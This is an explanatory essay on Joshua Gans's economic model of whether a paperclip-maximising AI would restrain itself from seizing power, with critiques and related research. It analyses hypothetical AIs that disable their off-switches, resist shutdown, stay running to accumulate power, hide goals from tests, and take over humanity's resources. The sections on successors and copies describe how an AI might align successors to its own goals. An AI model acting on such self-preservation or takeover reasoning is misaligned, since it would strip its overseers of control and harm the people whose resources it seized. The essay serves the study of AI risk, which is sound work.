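# Joshua Gans's "Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence": would a power-seeking AI restrain itself?

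## The paperclip scenario as an economic model

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans argued that a machine far more capable than people would, under certain conditions, hold back from seizing the world's resources. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people do, and Gans assumed one that goes on to surpass them. Philosophers and AI researchers had warned for years that people could lose control of such a machine even if its goal were trivial. Gans built an economic model using most of their assumptions and concluded that one step in their argument might fail. To gain power, the AI would have to build a second AI specialised in gaining it, and it could control that AI no better than people could control the first. Much of the model, though, concerns the conditions under which the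 AI would take everything.

Gans posted a first version of the paper to the preprint server arXiv in November 2017. That month he also explained the argument, which he called preliminary, in a post on the blog Digitopoly, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper as working paper 24352 in February 2018. In June 2018, Gans retold the argument in *AI and the paperclip problem* for the policy site VoxEU. He published the paper in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026 (volume 41, issue 4, pages 3057–3066).

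### Paperclips and the control problem

The scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in 2003 and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone programs an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and gives it the ability to learn better ways of doing so. In Gans's retelling, the AI becomes more ingenious than any person and diverts resources from every other activity into paperclips. People then try to stop it. Nobody gave the AI a wish to dominate anyone, but it cares only about paperclips and will make no more of them once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. Because it is much cleverer than its opponents, it will probably win.

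Giving the AI a modest target does not obviously remove the danger. Bostrom considers an AI with the goal of making one million paperclips and then stopping. After counting a million, it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it makes more to be safe. If the goal is exactly one million, it may instead devote resources to better and better ways of checking the count. Gans repeats this example, and his model needs something like it, because the danger he describes comes from an AI that always has a use for more resources.

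Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the general difficulty of ensuring that an AI more capable than its maker does not act against its maker's interests. The maker can try to limit the AI's abilities or shape its goals, but either approach has to succeed before the AI becomes too capable to correct.

The scenario looks familiar to economists. A shareholder who hires a manager, or a patient who relies on a surgeon, depends on someone who has their own goals and is hard to monitor. Economists call the person who delegates the principal and the person who acts the agent. The principal–agent problem is how to get the agent to serve the principal's interests anyway. The usual remedies are pay that depends on results, some monitoring, and the threat of dismissal. In his Digitopoly post, Gans said the paperclip scenario should worry his fellow economists because they know how hard it is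 to align incentives in such a relationship, and because some engineer somewhere could certainly switch on an AI of this kind.

The usual remedies, Gans writes, are imperfect in theory and in practice and cannot eliminate large-scale risks. A badly designed bonus scheme costs a firm some profit, and the firm can revise it the next year, but if an agent is able to take everything, people may be unable to correct even the first mistake. A contract that paid an AI for doing what people want would also require someone to describe what people want and program it in as the AI's reward, which Gans assumes people cannot do. The only sure protection he sees is to deny the agent any agency, which here means never building the AI. Since he expects somebody to build it regardless, he asks whether taking over would serve the AI's own goal.

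### The jungle economy

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) modeled an economy in which people take things from each other instead of trading, as they do in most economic models. Agents are ranked by strength, everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one has. The economy is in equilibrium when no agent wants to take anything from a weaker one. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledged that their model doesn't explain where strength comes from, assumes that using it uses up no resources, and doesn't let weak agents band together against a strong one. They defended the first omission by pointing out that standard models of trade don't explain where people got their initial possessions either.

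Piccione and Rubinstein assume that each agent in the original jungle can consume only a limited amount. The strongest takes what it can use, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking. They remark that without this limit, the strongest agent would get all the resources and the equilibrium would be uninteresting. The paperclip AI has no such limit, so Gans is studying the case they set aside.

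Gans's version has a continuous range of people, each with a strength s from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest). People with strength s hold resources f(s). There is also one AI, which starts with nothing. As in the original, power means being able to take all the resources of anyone weaker.

Gans also adopts a change to the model from Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*. In the original model, an agent could consider taking from only one weaker agent at a time. Houba and his co-authors imagine a strong agent who wants a pair of shoes when one weaker agent has the left shoe and another has the right. Neither shoe is any use alone, so the strong agent takes neither. They therefore let a strong agent take from several weaker ones at once, and Gans does the same. Without this change, an AI that needed both steel from one owner and electricity from another would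 take neither.

Gans then states the paperclip scenario as Proposition 1. If the AI is stronger than every human, and a little more would still let it make more paperclips even when it holds all the resources there are, then the only equilibrium is the one in which the AI takes everything. Gans rightly omits the proof as trivial, since if any person still held something, the AI would want it and could take it.

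This result holds whenever each person is weaker than the AI, even if people are not helpless. Because the jungle has no coalitions, an army is no stronger than its strongest soldier, and an AI slightly stronger than the strongest individual can rob all of humanity. The model does not include governments that might organise against such a machine.

### Why a paperclip maker would want everything

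Proposition 1 assumes that the AI can use everything, but with present methods it could not. Paperclips need certain metals and some machinery, and past a certain point another forest or wheat field would not increase output, so the AI would have no reason to take it. Research can change this, as in Gans's example of an AI that finds out how to turn wood products into suitable metals.

In the model, the AI spends an amount θ of resources on better technology and can then use r(θ) resources in total. The function r rises with spending, but more and more slowly. This leaves r(θ) − θ for making paperclips. The AI therefore keeps spending on research until the last unit spent brings only one more unit into use, or until there is nothing left to bring into use.

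Suppose, for illustration, that r(θ) = 2√θ and that the world contains 5 units of resources. The AI spends 1 unit on research, which makes 2 units usable, and stops there because further research would use more resources than it made available. It leaves the other 3 units untouched. Better technology therefore increases the resources the AI can use, but it can use all of the world's resources only if its research is productive enough. Bostrom's story assumes that it is, which may be right for a machine so much better at research than people are.

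### What power costs

The other assumption in Proposition 1, that the AI is stronger than everyone, also needs an explanation. A newly activated paperclip AI knows how to improve its production but has no special way to take things from others or protect what it has, so Gans sets its initial power at 0. To gain more, it has to use resources to learn methods of acquisition, which he says range from clever trading to violence. He writes c(s) for the resources needed to reach power s, and assumes that each further step up takes at least as many as the one before.

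The AI now has a calculation to make. If it chooses power y, it can take what everyone below y holds, and it has to pay c(y). It picks the y that makes this difference as large as possible:

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

Near any strength s, a small step up brings in resources at the rate f(s) and adds to the cost at the rate c′(s), the slope of the cost curve. Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough to send the AI all the way to y = 1, where it takes everything:

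- f(s) > c′(s) for every s, so that each step up brings in more than it costs.
- f′(s) ≤ c″(s) for every s, and f(1) > c′(1), so that the surplus from each step never grows as the AI climbs, and the last step still pays.

Gans presents these as alternatives, but the second condition implies the first. If the surplus never grows as power increases and is still positive at the highest level, it must be positive at every level. So there is in effect one condition, that at every level power is worth more to the AI than what it gives up to get it.

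A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Let f(s) = 1, so that everyone holds the same amount and total resources equal 1. Suppose first that acquiring power s uses up c(s) = s²/4 in resources. The slope of c is s/2, which is at most 1/2, while each step brings in resources at a rate of 1. The AI therefore seizes everything (y = 1), using 1/4 to acquire the power and keeping 3/4 for paperclips.

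Now suppose that gaining power takes four times as many resources, so c(s) = s². The slope is 2s, which reaches 1 at s = 1/2, so the AI stops at y = 1/2 and the stronger half of humanity keeps its property. The AI has seized half the world's resources and used 1/4 of the total to do it, which leaves it with 1/4. Taking total power would use up everything it seized and leave nothing to make paperclips from.

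The AI has the same goal and the same indifference to people in both cases, which differ only in how hard it is to gain power. Someone who fears AI takeover could reasonably reply that superior intelligence makes power easy to gain, so the first case is the realistic one. Gans offers no estimate of c(s) that would settle the matter, and it is hard to see how he could have obtained one.

The comfortable result in the second case also depends on whether people stronger than the AI would take what it has, which his formula leaves out. An AI that stops at y = 1/2 is weaker than half of humanity, and by the rules of the jungle any of those people could take its resources. They may not bother if they already have all they can use, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's version. If they would bother, stopping partway is worthless to the AI, and it should go to full power whenever that leaves it with a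 positive net return. If c(s) = 0.6s², for example, an AI with no one to fear would stop at five-sixths and net about 0.42. Going to full power would still net 0.40, and nobody could rob it there. Fear of stronger people can therefore lead the AI to a complete takeover that it would not otherwise have chosen.

### Paying for each step

So far the AI has been free to pay for its power out of everything it will eventually seize. But it starts with nothing, and Gans points out that it must already have taken enough from weak people to afford the power to rob stronger ones. At every level y on the way up, its takings so far must exceed the cost of the next small step:

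∫₀ʸ f(s) ds > c(y + dy)

The climb must therefore start for free, with c(0) = 0. Gans says philosophers usually explain this free start by supposing that the AI will persuade people to give it resources or trade services for them. After that, a smooth cost curve and a surplus on every step are enough for the AI to reach the top, because the surpluses from the lower steps cover the cost of the higher ones.

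A takeover can be very profitable and still fail this test. In another invented case, f(s) = 2s, so strong people are rich and weak people are poor, and c(s) = s/4. The world is again worth 1 and power over all of it costs 1/4, so a complete takeover would net 3/4, as much as in the cheap case above. But an AI at strength s has taken only s² from the people below it, which is less than the cost of s/4 until s reaches 1/4. The people it can rob at the start own too little to finance the next step, so the takeover never starts.

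An initial gift of resources would change that. In this example the shortfall never exceeds 1/64 of the world's resources, so an AI that started with slightly more than that could go on to acquire the rest. Gans assumes the AI starts with none, but a real company would presumably give such a system computers and a budget. Whether these were enough would again depend on the shape of the cost curve.

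All of these calculations assume that the AI can gain power directly by spending resources. Gans's case for self-restraint begins when he drops that assumption and asks who or what would do the work of acquiring power.

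## Why the paperclip AI would not switch on a power-seeking AI

Gans argues that a paperclip AI would need a second AI to gain power for it. He starts from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement and usually cite it as a reason to worry. Gans agrees that a paperclip AI would want a better machine if it made paperclips more efficiently. But to gain power, he argues, the AI would need a machine with a different goal.

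### Improvement through specialists

The argument has two assumptions:

- A1: An AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals.
- A2: Gaining power takes power-accumulation capabilities.

Together they mean that an AI cannot become powerful without switching on another AI whose goal is power.

Gans bases A1 on the division of labour. Charles Babbage proposed in 1832 that mental work benefits from specialisation, and Gans thinks the same should be true of AIs. A paperclip AI could study metals itself, but an AI that only studied metals would get further and improve faster. A research AI could, for example, work on turning wood into metal. A power-accumulation AI might attack buildings, pull them down and convert them into metal.

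This reasoning gives the paperclip AI grounds to prefer specialists, but it does not make them the only way to improve, so it supports a weaker claim than A1. Gans acknowledges that an AI could become more creative and more powerful on its own, but he excludes that route by assumption. An AI that saw specialists as a threat might well choose the slower route, and slow progress could be enough if nobody stopped it. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, calls A1 a strong assumption that his own version of the argument does not need.

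### When a maker loses control

Gans defines the control problem so that the maker can be either a person or a machine. A maker with strength s switches on an AI with strength s_A, and has a control problem if three conditions hold:

1. The AI and its maker have different interests.
2. The AI wants more resources than ∫₀ˢ f(s) ds, which is everything held by people no stronger than the maker.
3. The AI is stronger than its maker (s_A > s).

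A maker in this position loses everything. The condition about appetite is needed because an AI that wanted only a little could take it from people weaker than its maker and leave the maker alone.

Gans uses the definition to explain why an off-switch may not help. In a 2017 model by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI lets a person keep the switch because it is trying to serve that person, who may know something it doesn't. Gans points out that the AI and the person then have the same interests, so there was no control problem. A paperclip AI doesn't share its maker's interests, so it would try to disable the switch.

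Gans gives the paperclip AI a strength of 0, so when it is the maker, a new AI has nobody weaker to take resources from first. Any new AI that wants resources therefore wants too much, and any new AI with some power is stronger than its maker. The remaining condition, a difference in interests, follows from A1, because a specialist has its own targeted goal and a power-accumulation AI's goal is not paperclips.

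### The proof

Proposition 3 states that under A1 and A2, no AI will switch on a power-accumulation AI unless it is one itself. In Gans's proof, a power-accumulation AI seeks as much power as possible, so it spends everything it gets on gaining more. Its maker has no power, so the new AI can take the maker's resources too. A paperclip AI that switched it on would end up making no paperclips. The paperclip AI can make some if it leaves the new AI off, so it does.

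In one case from the previous section, reaching power s uses up s² in resources. An AI that wanted resources for paperclips would stop halfway, but one that wants power would continue to s = 1. By then it would have taken all of humanity's resources and used them up, leaving none to pass on to the paperclip AI.

Gans says the result would be the same if something compelled the new AI to hand over whatever resources it did not use to gain power. That depends on there always being more power to gain. Suppose power is easy to acquire, so that reaching strength s takes s²/4 of the world's resources. At s = 1, the new AI is stronger than everyone and still has 3/4 of the world's resources. If it could go no higher, the paperclip AI would receive that 3/4 and so would want to switch it on. If there is no ceiling, the new AI uses the rest to reach s = 2, even though there are no more resources to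 take from others. Gans's argument therefore needs an AI that keeps accumulating power after more power has stopped being useful.

Gans gave a less formal version on Digitopoly, in which the paperclip AI builds a "Terminator AI" and keeps the off-switch. The Terminator AI may become more intelligent than the paperclip AI, and would then have the same reason to get rid of it that the paperclip AI had to get rid of people.

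Unlike a power-accumulation AI, a research AI does not gain power directly. It has its own goal and would like more resources, but it cannot take them, and the paperclip AI can refuse to provide any. The remaining danger is that the research AI might build a power-accumulation AI to get resources for its research. But Proposition 3 also applies to the research AI. It would lose its resources to such an AI, just as the paperclip AI would, so it also refuses to build one. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI will switch on research AIs freely, and that a person who switches on a paperclip AI can count on keeping it under control.

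### Weak points in the proof

In Gans's proof, the paperclip AI makes no paperclips if it switches on the power-accumulation AI and some if it does not. But it is not clear how it could make any in the second case, since anyone in the jungle could rob an AI with no power. Gans has it acquire resources by trading with people, so people must be respecting its property. If they did not, it would make no paperclips either way and would have nothing to lose by switching on the power-accumulation AI. The AI therefore has a reason to restrain itself only if people already refrain from robbing it.

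The proof also treats the loss as certain. On Digitopoly, Gans wrote that the AI would have to be "100 percent certain" of keeping control before it went ahead. But an AI that saw some chance of keeping control might accept the risk if the possible gain were large enough. The proof's comparison between zero and a positive number cannot settle that case.

Gans assumes that the paperclip AI is completely powerless, but this matters less to his argument than one might expect. He says that if gaining power takes few enough resources to allow a complete takeover, the new AI will become stronger than its maker, however strong the maker is. In the jungle the point holds more widely. A helper weaker than its maker is no use for taking things, since the maker can already rob anyone the helper could. A useful helper must therefore be stronger than its maker, and so able to rob it.

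However, this is true only because the jungle has no coalitions. Real governments seize property through many officials and soldiers, none of whom could overthrow the government alone. A paperclip AI with a little power might likewise use a thousand small AIs, each too weak to threaten it. Like a government, it would then have to worry about them combining against it.

I find the harmlessness of research AIs the hardest part to accept.

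Gans describes gaining power as a kind of innovation, which an AI learns the same way it learns to make paperclips from new materials. His two specialist AIs differ mainly in whether the owner of the material has agreed. A method for turning buildings into metal works just as well on a building whose owner objects. A research AI could also give its discoveries to the paperclip AI, which would then gain power without a power-seeking AI ever existing. Gans rules this out only by assumption, in A2.

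Gans could reply that his paperclip AI understands all the implications of self-improvement, so it would foresee which research led to power and refuse to start it. People would be just as safe, although the AI would have to give up many useful discoveries. But this reply requires an unusual AI that can foresee everything its creations would do and yet cannot take a single paperclip from anyone. Bostrom's AI, by contrast, defeats people because it is cleverer than they are.

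Another economist, Robin Hanson of George Mason University, doubts that delegating to an agent is more dangerous when the agent is smarter. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that the economic literature on agency does not show this. He was talking about AIs that work for people, not about an AI and its successor. If the point carries over, people would have less to fear from a paperclip AI, and the paperclip AI would have less to fear from whatever it built, and so less reason to restrain itself. But that literature mostly concerns agents such as employees, whom the law prevents from taking their employer's property. The jungle has no such law, so a maker there loses everything to a stronger AI, regardless of how clever the new AI is.

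### Losing out through prices

Gans writes that if AIs remain powerless, they can get resources only through voluntary trade, so "humans cannot be made worse off" by a paperclip AI. This is true of the people who trade with it, since they could have refused, but the trade can still hurt other people.

Suppose a mill sells builders 100 tonnes of steel at $500 a tonne, and each tonne is worth $700 to them. A paperclip AI that has earned money by selling research offers $1,000 a tonne and buys all of it. The mill gains $50,000, and the builders lose the $20,000 benefit they got from buying the steel, although nobody has taken anything they owned. People as a group are $30,000 better off, so the mill could compensate the builders and still profit, but nothing in Gans's model would make it do so.

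Similarly, people who sell what the AI sells earn less, as human researchers would if it offered research cheaply. A paperclip AI always has a use for more resources, so it could keep bidding up the price of land and energy as long as it had money. Someone who owned nothing and whose work an AI did for less might be unable to afford food, even though every transaction was voluntary. Gans's claim is reasonable for humanity's total income, but it doesn't hold for every person's income.

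Some people had proposed barring AIs from owning property, but it was unclear how anyone could enforce such a ban against a superintelligent machine. Gans suggests that property rules might enforce themselves, because they could protect an AI more than breaking them would benefit it. This is a better argument for letting AIs own property than for forbidding it, because the paperclip AI holds back to avoid losing its paperclips, and a ban could leave it with less to lose.

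### Charging an AI for the harm it does

Voluntary trade doesn't protect someone who lives downwind of a paperclip factory but doesn't trade with it. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose charging AIs for this kind of harm. Each agent, human or machine, reports how much it would gain or lose from each possible course of action. A central mechanism chooses the course of action with the highest total value, and each agent pays for the loss its participation causes the others. With these payments, no agent gains by misreporting what an outcome is worth to it.

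If another factory is worth 10 to the paperclip AI and would do 6 in total harm to everyone else, the AI builds it and pays 6. If the harm would be 15, the mechanism blocks it. Ng and his co-authors expect this to stop paperclip production, because each additional paperclip brings the AI a smaller reward while other agents gain more from preventing it. The declining reward is a significant concession, since Gans's AI never stops wanting more.

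Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their method only works among agents of roughly similar strength. If one superintelligent agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's, production stops only when that agent wants it to. Gans's argument requires no central mechanism or rivals of similar strength, but it assumes that the AI starts out powerless and fears what it might build.

Prices can fail even among equals. Ng and his co-authors simulated two oil refineries bidding for 15,000 pollution permits. When each refinery bid what the permits were worth to it, the auction raised about $11 million, or roughly $750 a permit. Learning programs that sought only their own profit brought the average price down to $100. Programs that the researchers rewarded for joint profit learned to bring it down to zero just by observing how many permits each refinery held. The fixed number of permits still limited pollution,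 but the refineries paid nothing to pollute within that limit.

### People who build power-seeking AIs

Proposition 3 applies only to AIs with some goal other than power, and a person could switch on a power-accumulation AI directly. In his VoxEU column, Gans warned that people who create such AIs may be a greater existential threat than the paperclip AI. By his definition, these people would also have a control problem, so anyone with the paperclip AI's foresight would refuse to create one. He evidently expects less foresight from people, and there are so many of them that it takes only one reckless person to create a power-accumulation AI. The same risk would arise if there were many paperclip AIs, because any one of them could misjudge the danger.

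In a later paper, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, Gans (2025) concluded that a responsible developer could not protect the public from a dangerous AI that others were free to build. He assumed conditions that favoured the developer, in which the risks of AGI are real, a safe version is possible, and some funders will accept lower profits to support it. The harm comes from "unrestricted" AGI products, which for-profit firms can also develop and sell.

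In *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, a post written shortly after OpenAI's 2023 boardroom crisis, Gans argued that a for-profit firm has more reason than a responsible developer to win the race to AGI, and more money to spend on winning. The responsible developer sells only the safe version and has to cover its costs. A for-profit firm with no competitors would sell both versions and charge more to customers who insisted on the unrestricted one, so it would earn more from developing AGI first than the responsible developer would.

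If the responsible developer won anyway, it could keep the others out only if they could not recover their development costs by competing with it. Gans thinks they would more likely enter. Competition would then lower the price of unrestricted AGI and more people would use it, the opposite of what the developer wanted. A developer that expects this is better off not racing. In an earlier version of the paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* (2023), Gans said that such a developer had neither the incentive nor the ability to limit unrestricted AGI once it was competing. In the published version, the developer has the ability, but the financial cost is prohibitive.

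The paperclip AI's restraint protects people because, in the 2018 model, nobody else builds the power-accumulation AI. A responsible developer's restraint achieves much less, since a competitor will build the AI that the developer declines to build. Gans ends his post by suggesting that lasting safety would require governments to run AGI development themselves, and do so globally.

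## Whether an AI could pass its goals on to a more capable one

Gans's argument attracted little attention among people who study AI risk. Those who responded mostly questioned its premises that an AI must create a separate agent to improve and that it could not pass its goals on to that agent. If either premise is false, a successor, meaning a more capable AI that a paperclip AI builds or becomes, poses much less of a threat to it.

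In December 2017, within weeks of the first draft, a reviewer surveying the year's AI safety papers liked the economic model but saw no need for specialists with goals of their own. Even if different AIs had to do different jobs, the reviewer wrote, their maker could give them different abilities and the same goal. The reviewer did take from the paper the possibility that people would build an AI clever enough to see that it could not improve itself safely, and that progress would then stop, but warned against relying on this.

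In a short online discussion of Gans's VoxEU column in 2018, one reader admired how well the paper modelled the situation and wanted more economic models of this kind, but suspected that its assumptions would not generally hold. By 2024, Gans's paper was the only earlier academic work Salib knew of that had formally examined whether an AI able to improve itself would have a reason to do so. He called it excellent, and suggested that its contestable assumptions might explain why it had started no debate. He had in mind the need for specialists and the assumption that an AI cannot solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its maker wants. Gans gives reasons for the second assumption, at least where the new AI seeks power.

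### Improving without a new agent

In Gans's model, an AI that learns and reprograms itself becomes a different entity. He asks whether the old AI could commit the new one to its original goals, and says he cannot answer this in the paper. If an "integrated" AI could keep its goal while it learned, he says, it could gain power without creating a separate agent, and it would take everything if each increase in power gained it more than it used up. Gans thinks AI researchers and philosophers should concentrate on whether an AI can keep its goals this way, and he says he is not calling for complacency.

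Critics of Salib's version of the argument listed several ways an AI could improve itself that don't seem to change its goal. It could run on faster processors, start more copies of itself, learn more about the world, or train narrow AIs to use as tools. None of these obviously requires it to give resources to an agent with a different goal. For example, a program that only finds security flaws in software would have no use for money the AI stole with its help.

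Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly safe improvement, but he has two reservations. Getting the hardware might take many steps in the physical world, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, and people might notice. Speed might also change what the AI wants. A simulated human brain running at enormous speed would solve problems differently from the original person and would struggle with a world that seemed very slow. The first reservation seems weaker, since companies rent thousands of processors without building a factory, and an AI with money might do the same.

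When discussing an earlier draft, Salib suggested that "self-improvement" should cover only changes that could plausibly alter an AI's goals in unplanned ways. He thought other changes were less likely to transform what an AI could do. This definition makes his argument easier to defend but its conclusion less reassuring. Even if an AI refused every risky change, the safe ones could still make it too powerful for people to stop, and nobody knows how much they would increase its abilities.

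Several readers asked why an AI could not retrain itself gradually, check its goals after each change, and restore a backup if they had shifted. Salib, writing as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, replied that an AI with new goals would want to protect them rather than restore the old ones. He allowed that an AI might foresee such a shift and stop in time, but doubted it could do so unless it could monitor the parts of itself that held its goals.

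His reply works against an AI that experiments on itself without supervision. But an AI could leave an unmodified version of itself in control to test the modified one before releasing it, much as one commenter proposed. The unmodified version would need tests that could catch a more capable AI hiding its goals. People have the same difficulty with the AIs they build, so Salib's argument holds without Gans's assumption that improvement requires a separate agent, as long as there is a real chance that improvement will change the goal.

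### Copying the goal

People have trouble giving an AI their goals partly because nobody has managed to write those goals down. A paperclip AI seems better placed, because somebody has already programmed its goal. In the 2018 discussion, one reader argued that copying this code would be much easier than turning human values into code. Another replied that code for a goal isn't necessarily in a module that can be taken out and reused. In a conventional program, the instruction to count paperclips might be a single line. A modern AI is a neural network, in which training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and nobody can simply identify the numbers that encode its goal of making paperclips.

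Gans had considered a version of this objection. He imagines a paperclip AI that builds a power-seeking helper and gives it the goal of supplying resources for paperclips. The helper would gain power, seize resources, and hand over either the resources or the methods it had used. It ought then to switch itself off, its work finished. To explain why this might fail, Gans draws on the economics of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that cannot specify everything the parties care about.

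But switching off is irreversible, and the helper cannot be certain that nobody will need it again. Gans argues that it will stay on if it sees any chance of being needed, and will keep accumulating power if it sees any chance of needing more. It will do this with resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. The two AIs will then have different interests, and the helper will be the stronger.

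Suppose the helper has collected 100 units of resources and sees a 1% chance that a hidden rival will take them all. It could remove the risk by spending 10 units on more power. The paperclip AI would prefer that the helper hand everything over now, because it would then get 99 units on average instead of 90. But a helper whose only goal is to complete its task would spend the 10 units, and might then spend more to remove some smaller doubt.

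A helper that wanted as many paperclips as possible would hand over the resources, because spending them on needless precautions would mean fewer paperclips. Gans's helper conflicts with its maker because the helper's job can be finished, while the maker's goal never ends. Uncertainty about whether the job is finished doesn't create the conflict by itself. The paperclip AI could avoid the conflict by giving the helper the same goal it has. To rule that out, Gans would need to explain why an exact copy of the goal could also go wrong.

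### Copies that become rivals

Salib gives such a reason in a working paper dated May 2023, which the legal and national security site Lawfare published in revised form a year later. He begins with a case much like Gans's Terminator AI, in which a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel and the new AI destroys its maker. Giving the new AI its maker's goal seems the obvious remedy.

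Salib points out that this depends on exactly what the goal is. If the first AI wants there to be more paperclips, it should not mind whether it or the more capable AI makes them. But if it wants to make more paperclips itself, a more capable AI with an exact copy of that goal would also want to make them itself. The two would compete for steel, and the more capable one would have a reason to eliminate the other.

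Salib expects AIs to have goals of the second kind, because training normally has to reward an AI for what it does. An AI that earned a reward whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little about making them. But rewarding an AI for its own paperclips could produce either goal. If the AI is the only paperclip maker in its training environment, wanting more paperclips to exist and wanting to make them itself lead to the same actions and earn the same reward.

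The paperclip AI could try to prevent rivalry with the new AI by arranging for a single copy of an objective function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour during training, to reward them both. It could also retrain itself using its existing objective function, and so become its own successor. Either way, the new AI would have no separate score to pursue at the old one's expense.

### Goals that training did not intend

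Salib's main objection to sharing an objective function is that the first AI may not care about it. He relies on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that went along with the intended one during training but differs from it. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained an AI by rewarding it only for opening locked chests, each of which used up one key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

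Salib's larger example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to care about food and sex, and most did not change their priorities after learning about evolution. Salib asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving for a guarantee that their descendants would be 20% more fertile on average.

He applies this to an AI that earned its rewards by bending metal into paperclips and came to value the bending. It builds a successor and trains it with the same objective function. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, earns large rewards for it, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but it is a disaster for the first AI because it will use metal for casting that could have gone into bending. An AI that foresaw this would not want to build the successor or become it.

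Salib gives three reasons to expect this to happen often. Many other goals fit the same rewards, so an AI is likely to pick up one of them first, and further training may then reinforce it. It is also easier to plan around something concrete, such as finding food, than around the number of one's distant descendants. Finally, an AI that openly pursues a high score may find ways to cheat, and its developers will probably discard it when they notice.

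These are good reasons to doubt that an AI will value exactly what its objective function measures, but they don't show that two AIs with the same objective function will value different things. If the second AI learned in similar circumstances, it might also come to value bending. A commenter on the post *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* made a similar argument, expecting AIs to have an easier alignment problem than people because any two machine-learning processes would tend to produce minds more like each other than like human minds. Salib's successor differs from its maker because it finds a better method. Finding better methods is the purpose of building a more capable AI, but a better method need not always produce a new goal.

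To be sure that a more capable AI shared its goals, the first AI would have to pass on the goals it had actually learned. Salib argues that it could do this only by finding them among its billions of parameters, which nobody knows how to do reliably for human-built AIs. The same difficulty makes a self-centred goal hard to repair. An AI that wanted to bend metal itself could build a safe helper if it could change "metal that I bend" to "metal that my maker bends", but it would first have to find that part of the goal.

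There may, however, be ways to pass a trait from one model to another without finding it in the first or describing it to the second. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. The researchers transferred harmful tendencies in a similar way.

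The transfer generally failed when the two models started from different base models, which would seriously limit an AI that wanted to build a successor of a new design. The second model was also no more capable than the first, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a goal that has to guide an AI's actions in unfamiliar situations. The experiment weakens Salib's claim that an AI must be able to read its goals to pass them on. But an AI using this method would still need a way to check that its successor had learned the right goals and nothing else.

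### Running many copies

An AI could avoid the dangers of retraining by making exact copies of itself, which would start with the same goals. Salib objects that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members intended, and that copies of an AI with a self-centred goal would be rivals. Critics replied that an AI could reduce both risks by deleting each copy once its task was done and forbidding copies from copying themselves.

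An AI could also put copies of itself to work on the alignment problem. Buck, a commenter on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, made this point and linked to Gans's VoxEU column. Buck agreed that an AI would have to solve an alignment problem of its own, but compared the AI to a newly uploaded human brain, which could run many copies of itself. The post's author replied that Gans had put his claim much too strongly, and added that it might not be very hard for an AI to control another AI and that copies would probably be easier to manage than heavily altered successors.

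Another commenter warned that copies of an AI might be more like separate people than one would expect. Copying a language model does not guarantee that each copy will keep acting as the same character, and copies that argued with each other might not agree. The risk seems greatest when copies work for a long time on different things. An AI that used copies for short research tasks would face less risk, though it would still have to judge whether their proposals for aligning a successor were sound.

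### Aligning one small step at a time

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a mathematical version of the problem in 2013. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve of building a similar agent, which would approve of building another, and so on. Their agents act only when they can prove that an action serves their goal. To approve a successor that works the same way, an agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true.

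A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes it difficult for an AI to prove that a more capable successor will serve its goals. The theorem implies that a consistent system of proof cannot show in general that everything it proves is true. In the simplest version, an agent can therefore vouch only for a successor that uses a weaker system of proof, and that successor can vouch only for one that uses a weaker system still. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this but left much of the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any real AI would have to. Their result shows that copying a goal perfectly does not give an agent a proof that its successor will serve that goal, though an AI that accepted strong evidence instead might build the successor anyway.

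A 2025 post, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, describes a way to gather such evidence. It is a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would almost certainly lose control of a superintelligent AI. According to the post, people could start with AIs about as capable as human researchers and have them align a slightly more capable AI. That AI would then align the next, so no AI would have to align one vastly more capable than itself.

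In the post's example, people start with an AI they can trust with research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, and ask it to build one they can trust with 24-month tasks. The first AI can check work it could not have done itself by having many copies examine parts of it, or by testing the new AI on forecasts about past events whose outcomes only the first AI knows. The post also describes 10,000 simulated researchers working at ten times human speed. Together they would do more than 8,000 researcher-years of work in a month, but reasoning that had to be done one step at a time would make only ten months' worth of human progress.

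The post describes a method for keeping AIs loyal to people, but a paperclip AI could use the same method to keep its successors making paperclips. If the method works, Gans and Salib are wrong to expect a capable AI to hold back for long. The AI could start by building successors it can check, and stop building new ones whenever it is no longer confident that they would be loyal.

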